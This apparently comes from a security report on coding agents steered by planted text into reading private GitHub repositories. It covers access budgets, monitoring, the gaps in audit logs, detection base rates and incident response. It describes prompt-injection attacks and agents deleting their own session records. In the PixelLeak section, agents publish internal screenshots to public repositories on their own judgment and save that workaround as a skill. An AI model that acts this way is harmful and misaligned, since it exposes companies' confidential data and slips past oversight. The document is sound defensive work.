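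Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose limiting an agent's extra access with a budget that runs down while the agent holds extra permissions. In their simulation, planted text steers an agent into requesting a user's private repositories one by one. The agent gains read access to eight of 48 before the budget runs out and the system withdraws access to all eight. A separate rule stops the agent from publishing what it reads. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it on a real agent. Reading eight private repositories outside the task would still be serious, so a budget is no substitute for refusing the first request.

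*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead judges each operation when it happens, by intercepting requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. Fixed rules settle routine requests, and a model assesses the others by how necessary and how safe they are for the task. Nobody has to predict which files the task will need. Unlike CapScope's checks, the system also covers scripts that the agent runs. In a test of 340 attacks, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. It added an average of 47 seconds per task.

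But AgentBouncer would probably not stop the agent from reading payroll code in the same repository. Its fixed rules treat reads within the project as harmless, and the model may allow an operation that looks safe even when it is unclear why the task needs it. The design focuses on preventing damage and keeping data from leaving the machine.

A company could also use finished tasks to improve its predictions. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to check whether a permission requested by a project's instruction file is necessary. The method removes the permission, reruns the task and checks whether the resulting program passes its tests. The same method could show whether past billing fixes needed the shared library. If they did, the company could allow access to it for similar tasks. Each check requires another run, and its result depends on what the tests cover. If they don't cover the rounding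 error, the agent could appear to succeed without the library and leave the bug in place.

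## Detecting out-of-scope reads and responding to them

A harness or gateway that refuses a read can log an error for someone to investigate, but if the agent's permissions are broader than its task, an out-of-scope read succeeds and produces no error. Suppose planted text sends the agent that is fixing the billing bug to the payroll repository. GitHub receives a request with a valid token that covers that repository. The request also resembles ordinary exploration, because an agent tracing the bug might open several repositories before it finds the faulty shared library. To tell a steered read from ordinary exploration, an investigator needs to know what the user asked for and what the agent had read just before the request.

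### What a useful record contains

| Field | Question it helps to answer | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Which reads belong to the same run? | Harness |
| Task | What did the user ask for? | Harness |
| Person represented | Whose access did the agent use? | Platform's audit log or gateway |
| Token | Which credential opened the repository? | Platform's audit log |
| Repository | Was this code part of the task? | Platform's audit log or gateway |
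| Path | Which file did the agent open? | Gateway for GitHub tools, harness for built-in tools, operating system for commands |
| Time | What happened first? | All of them |
| Content read just before | Could planted text have caused the read? | Harness |

The platform's audit log is the hardest log for a steered agent to tamper with, because GitHub keeps it. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, an entry typically includes the account, the repository, the token's scopes and a hash of the token, which lets an investigator group entries by token without seeing the token. It also includes the user agent, a short self-reported description of the program making the request. These fields don't include the user's request to the agent.

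The harness has the request, the tool calls and their results, but it often saves them on the machine the agent is using. A steered agent may delete them there, as in Fu and colleagues' experiment. A company that wants to rely on these session records should copy them to another machine as the harness writes them.

A gateway runs outside the agent's control. GitHub's Agentic Workflows logs tool calls at the gateway, network destinations at the firewall and details of model requests at the proxy. Other gateways organise model traffic by task. Coder's *Audit AI sessions* describes one that groups requests into threads. Each thread starts with a human prompt and includes the tool calls that followed.

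Only the operating system can reliably record the read when a program opens a file without passing its contents to the model, as the malicious code did in Zhu and colleagues' tests. But an ordinary build can open thousands of files, and the operating system has no record of which ones the task required.

Investigators can also confuse the agent with the person it represents. *Investigate agent activity*, from SecureAuth, warns that SecureAuth's gateway lists the agent as the actor on every tool call, so an alert that uses the actor field "will blame Claude Code rather than the person". GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes log entries for GitHub's own agents, which have separate fields for the session and the person who started it. An agent that uses a developer's personal token probably appears under her name, without those fields. If she runs three agents with the same token,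 investigators have to guess which session produced each GitHub entry. Giving each session its own token would solve this and also narrow the agent's access.

### Which reads GitHub records

What GitHub records depends on how the agent reached the code and which plan the company has.

| Read | What GitHub records | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a repository (copying all of it) or fetching later changes | A Git event | Enterprise Cloud, GitHub's hosted plan for large companies; kept for seven days |
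| API request to a private repository | An event, if the endpoint is one GitHub considers relevant to security | Only in a stream, after an enterprise owner turns these events on |
| API request to a public repository | No event in the stream | None |
| Anything a Copilot agent reads in a session | Prompts, responses and tool calls | Preview for enterprises whose accounts the company manages; the last 48 hours, or longer if streamed |
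| Opening a file in a local clone | No event | None |

GitHub keeps most audit log entries for 180 days but Git events for only seven days, according to GitHub's *Exporting audit log activity for your enterprise*. A downloaded export of Git events also omits events initiated in the browser or through an API. Enterprise Cloud customers have been able to export Git events or retrieve them through an API since 2021, when GitHub published *Audit Log Git events and REST API are generally available*. Companies that run GitHub on their own servers can choose how long to keep the log and whether it includes Git events, as GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise* explains.

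GitHub lists three Git events, for cloning, fetching and pushing, and none for opening a file in an existing copy. If a developer cloned the payroll repository last month and a steered agent opens it on her laptop today, the clone event has already expired and the read creates no new one. Even a recent clone event shows only that someone copied the repository, not which files the agent opened afterwards.

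The agent in the Pacman attack read private files without cloning anything. It used GitHub's MCP server, which calls GitHub's API. A company can get records of such calls by setting up a stream, which continuously copies audit events to storage or monitoring software that the company chooses. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* describes this feature as available only to enterprise owners, so an individual developer like the one in that attack cannot use it. A stream also covers only events that happen after someone turns it on, and including API requests requires a further setting.

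GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025) mentions in passing that the stream omits public repositories. In an attack like GitLost, the stream might therefore contain the read of the private README but not the earlier read of the public issue. The company could see that private code had been read but have no evidence of what prompted it.

Session records can supply that evidence. On 2 July 2026, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced that eligible enterprises could stream prompts, responses and tool calls from every Copilot client, including the command line and code editors. Before then, companies had to collect records of local sessions themselves, and GitHub says some used custom hooks. The new stream doesn't cover other companies' agents. GitHub also truncates requests and responses to keep each record within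 one megabyte. Since some harnesses resend the whole prompt at every step, requests in a long session could exceed the limit, and the part GitHub cuts might contain the planted text.

Session records put any private code the agent reads into the company's monitoring software, where the security team and perhaps an outside vendor can see it. Access to the records should therefore be at least as restricted as access to the code in them.

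### Datadog's searches for stolen access

Datadog's *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026) shows what an investigator can do with GitHub's log alone. The monitoring software company tracked several overlapping campaigns that used GitHub's API to map companies' repositories and staff. These campaigns used scraping programs and stolen tokens, not steered coding agents, but the defender faced the same difficulty because most of the requests were valid and succeeded.

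Most of the activity targeted public data. Datadog confirmed more than 50 "ghost" accounts that had been created two to five years earlier and left dormant. They sent requests across many organisations for one to three weeks and then stopped. Each account looked unremarkable on its own, and Datadog saw the pattern only when it compared activity across its customers' organisations.

In another campaign, around the end of 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from legitimate GitHub users. Dozens of the users' accounts sent requests to a single organisation within a few minutes, trying but failing to reach private repositories. In a third case, a program that identified itself as `repo-dumper` got into a private repository, and the audit log contained clone events and API requests to private paths. Datadog already knew the two accounts involved from earlier failed attempts.

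Datadog published three searches for successful access to private repositories.

| Event | What happened | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| `api.request` | A program requested data through the API | Private repository, successful response, OAuth or personal access token |
| `git.clone` | Someone copied a repository with Git | Private repository, OAuth or personal access token |
| `repo.download_zip` | Someone downloaded a repository as a ZIP file | Private repository, OAuth or personal access token |

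The searches need some adapting because the field that marks a repository as private has a different name in clone events, and a search that used one name throughout would miss some events. The token conditions also leave out the installation tokens that many automated workflows use. Searching for only one of the three events would miss code that an attacker obtained another way.

These searches don't distinguish abuse from legitimate access, so at a company with 200 private repositories they would return a large amount of ordinary work by developers and agents. Datadog suggests learning which user agents are normal and investigating unusual ones, especially those that reach private repositories. This is a good way to find `repo-dumper`, but it is much less useful against a steered agent. Such an agent typically works through the developer's usual software, with her token and from her own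 computer, so the user agent, token and network address are all familiar.

An investigator may still be able to detect the agent from which repository it read and when. They could list the private repositories opened with each token in an hour and compare that list with the developer's assigned work. This would flag the payroll read if the developer had no payroll tasks that day, but not the same read by the reviewer who works on payroll every week. Datadog does not report how many attacks its searches catch or how many false alarms they raise, and it warns that more companies now have legitimate homemade tools with similar names.

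### Ways to recognise a steered session

The simplest test compares each read with the task's declared scope. If that scope is the billing repository, a read of payroll triggers an alert whatever the planted text contained, and so does a read of the shared library. Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks often needed something outside their initial limits, so this test could produce many false alarms on real work. Unlike a block, an alert lets the agent continue while someone checks, but the agent has already read the code by then.

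A monitor can compare a session with the agent's past behaviour without needing a declared scope. If an agent usually opens two repositories in a session and now opens 15, the session is worth reviewing. But a legitimate company-wide update might also touch 15 repositories, and a steered agent that opens a single extra file can stay well within the normal range, as Noma's agent did when it fetched one README.

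A more specific sign is that the agent reads private code soon after reading text from a stranger. GitHub's integrity and secrecy labels could help find this sequence. The signal works best for an agent that rarely reads outsiders' text. A triage agent starts every session by reading a stranger's issue, so the sequence adds little information beyond the private read itself. The labels also don't cover command output, so a check based on them would miss text planted there.

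GitHub's filtering log records each item the gateway removed because its source wasn't trusted enough, along with the tool, the item's author and the reason. Those items never reached the model, so they can't have steered it. They may show investigators that an attacker was trying, but the text that steered the model will be among the items the gateway let through.

A company can also plant a decoy, such as a repository or credential file that no task should ever need. Almost any read of it is suspicious, so false alarms stay low if backup programs and search tools leave it alone. A decoy is most likely to catch an agent that an attacker has told to look for anything valuable. If the malicious input names a specific target, such as the payroll repository, the agent can go straight there without touching the decoy. An agent might also open a decoy credential file on its own while searching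 for another token after a login error, so an alert doesn't prove that there was an attack.

The most flexible method is a second model that reads the session and judges whether each step serves the user's request. If the task were to fix rounding errors, it could accept opening a shared library but flag opening payroll rates. Anthropic's auto mode classifier caught 94.3% of exfiltration attempts, which is the closest measured result to a detection rate for out-of-scope reads.

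The text that steered the agent can also mislead a model reviewing the agent's actions. Giving the reviewer only the user's request and a list of the files the agent opened would reduce that risk, but it might then lack the context to recognise a legitimate read outside the expected files. The agent's own warnings are a poor substitute for any of these methods, since in Zhu and colleagues' experiment they often came after the malicious code had run.

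### Why most alerts can be false

Because steered sessions are rare, even a detector that catches most of them and wrongly flags few others can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical month, a company runs 10,000 agent sessions, and an attacker steers 10 of them. The company's detector catches 95% of steered sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it raises about 110 alarms, of which about 100 are false.

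- The detector flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 steered sessions on average.
- It also flags 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 ordinary sessions.
- The share of alerts that are real is 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9), or about 9%.

If *p* is the share of sessions an attacker has steered, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The next table changes one of these numbers at a time.

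| Change to the example | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| The detector catches every steered session | 10 | 99.9 | 9% |
| The false alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| Only one session is steered | 0.95 | 100.0 | 1% |

Cutting false alarms improves the result a great deal, while catching the last few attacks barely changes it. The last row may be closer to most companies' situation, because Nakibly and Babo found few attacks on GitHub, although they counted pieces of text, not sessions. Their own classifier raised mostly false alarms, and only about 3% of the items it labelled as attacks were real.

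Requiring two signs can reduce false alarms. Suppose the company investigates a flagged session only if a second test also flags it, and that this test catches 90% of steered sessions and flags 5% of ordinary ones. If the two tests make independent errors, about 8.6 real alerts and 5.0 false ones remain, so 63% are real, but the company misses one more attack. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent. For instance, a broad but legitimate task can take an agent outside its declared scope and also make it behave differently than it has before.

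How many false alarms a company can accept depends on how long each one takes to resolve. At an hour each, the 109 alerts in the original example would take a security analyst almost three weeks. If the harness instead asked the developer whether she meant the agent to open payroll, it would interrupt about one session in 90, and she could usually answer in seconds because she knows the task. Asking her is reasonable even though only 9% of the alerts are correct, provided the harness asks before the read and names the repository.

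### PixelLeak: internal images published without an attacker

Behaviour that looks like theft may involve no attacker. On 29 September 2026, the security company Glow reported that coding agents had been creating public repositories and uploading companies' internal screenshots to them. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 images in over 900 repositories, published by developers at more than 300 organisations. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* reports 343 organisations.

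The cases Glow investigated began when a developer asked an agent to show that a visual change worked. Reviewers needed before-and-after pictures. GitHub let people attach images to a pull request in a browser but not through its command-line program, and images in a private repository did not display properly in the pull request. Some agents got around this by putting the pictures in a public repository.

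Glow reproduced the behaviour using Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. Its researchers asked the agent to change the header colour of a private Minesweeper game and show that the result looked right. The agent created a public repository for two screenshots, explaining that GitHub could not show reviewers an image from a private one. It had treated the reviewers' need to see the screenshots as permission to make them public. Its account of its reasoning showed no sign of instructions from a third party.

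The images included a utility company's billing records at one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, and a withdrawal screen for a named client at a financial services firm. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers used gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the agent had found the tool on its own.

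A detector for out-of-scope reads would probably have missed these leaks. The agents took images of the screens they had been asked to change, so the material was often within the task, and the only problem was that it went to public repositories. A detector for unexpected public repositories would have flagged the leaks, but an analyst would have been wrong to conclude that an attacker had steered the agents.

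At one software vendor, even a comparison with past behaviour would soon have stopped working. Agents there began posting screenshots publicly in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill, a reusable set of instructions, for use on every development ticket. They went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, and descriptions of unreleased features. A detector using those weeks as its baseline would have treated publishing internal images as normal.

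The leaks also didn't appear in the logs that security teams usually check. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username rather than the company's organisation. The agent ran on the employee's laptop, and the company's audit log doesn't cover personal accounts. A record from the harness or the laptop could have revealed the upload.

Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out that Glow did not publish its method for finding or counting the images, or say whether outsiders had downloaded any. Glow also sells security software for the machines these agents run on. Its account of the cause is still convincing, because the laboratory test reproduced it and GitHub's command-line program did lack image attachments. GitHub added them on 1 September, which removes the main reason for the workaround. The feature doesn't work on the version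 of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, so agents there may still look for another way to attach images.

### The order of a response

A company usually has to act before it knows whether an attacker was involved. If an alert shows that the billing agent has opened the payroll repository, the team should respond in this order.

1. Stop the session.
2. Revoke the token.
3. Preserve the record.
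4. List what the agent read.
5. Replace the secrets in that code.
6. Search for the planted text elsewhere.

Stopping the session prevents further reads and may prevent publication of what the agent has already read. GitHub's Agentic Workflows posts comments and pull requests only after the agent exits, so cancelling the whole run in time can keep payroll code off a public page. The team should also stop any sub-agents, which might otherwise continue the work. If the agent is running in a disposable environment, the team should pause or copy that environment rather than delete it, because it may hold the only record of the agent's commands.

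Revoking a token that has left the machine cuts off anyone else who holds it, which stopping the agent does not do. Revocation is worthwhile even for an installation token that will expire within the hour. If the agent could read other saved tokens, such as the backup script's token, which gives access to 40 repositories, those need revoking too. This may interrupt backups and other programs that use the same tokens. Before revoking a token, the team should note its identifier, which they will need to find its entries in GitHub's log.

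Some of the records expire quickly. Copilot's session data is available through GitHub's API for only 48 hours, and Git events are lost after seven days unless the company has been streaming them. Starting a stream after the incident does not recover earlier events. The team should save the harness's session file and the gateway's log. It should also save the text of every issue and comment the agent read, because an attacker can edit or delete what they wrote. These copies may contain payroll code and live credentials, so they belong in restricted storage.

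The list of reads should combine all these sources. GitHub's entries for the token show which private repositories were opened, the gateway and harness records show individual files, and the operating system's records may show files that a command opened. The team should remove duplicates, since GitHub warns that its stream can deliver an event more than once. If the agent cloned a repository and nobody recorded what it opened, the team should assume it could have read everything, including old versions of files. The team should also separate code the agent only opened from code that left the company, because only the code that left is certain to have reached someone without permission.

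A company may have to search well beyond its own repositories to find what leaked. Glow recommends checking the personal accounts of everyone who contributes to private code, including former employees. It also suggests checking gists (short files that people share on GitHub) and releases, because images attached to a release don't appear in the repository's list of files. Ordinary scanners read text and can miss a password in a screenshot. Glow advises removing exposed material everywhere it exists and asking anyone with a copy to delete it, although the company can't confirm that they have.

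The team can't undo a leak of payroll code, but it can replace the passwords and tokens in that code. It should replace the secrets in every file the agent read, including old versions of files, even without evidence of a leak, because the agent may have sent them out in a form nobody recognised. The team should also check whether anyone has used each secret since the incident. If a secret gives access to another group of repositories, the team has to repeat the last two steps for those repositories.

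To find the planted text, the team should start with what the agent read shortly before its first out-of-scope read. They should look at the raw text, including hidden comments, and then search other issues, pull requests and files for the same wording. The attacker may have varied the wording, so it also helps to check everything else the same account posted. Session records can show which other agents read the text, and the team should check those sessions even if they produced no alert. Instruction files and saved skills need particular attention because a steered agent may have written the attacker's instructions into a file that later sessions load.

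If the search finds no planted text, the agent may have overstepped on its own, as in PixelLeak. The team should still replace the exposed secrets, and then look for the obstacle the agent was trying to get around and for any skill in which agents have saved the workaround. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, quotes Glow's advice that security teams, not individual developers, should control whether agents can work unattended. Whether or not the search finds planted text, the company should narrow the token's permissions before restarting the agent, since the old ones would allow the same read again.
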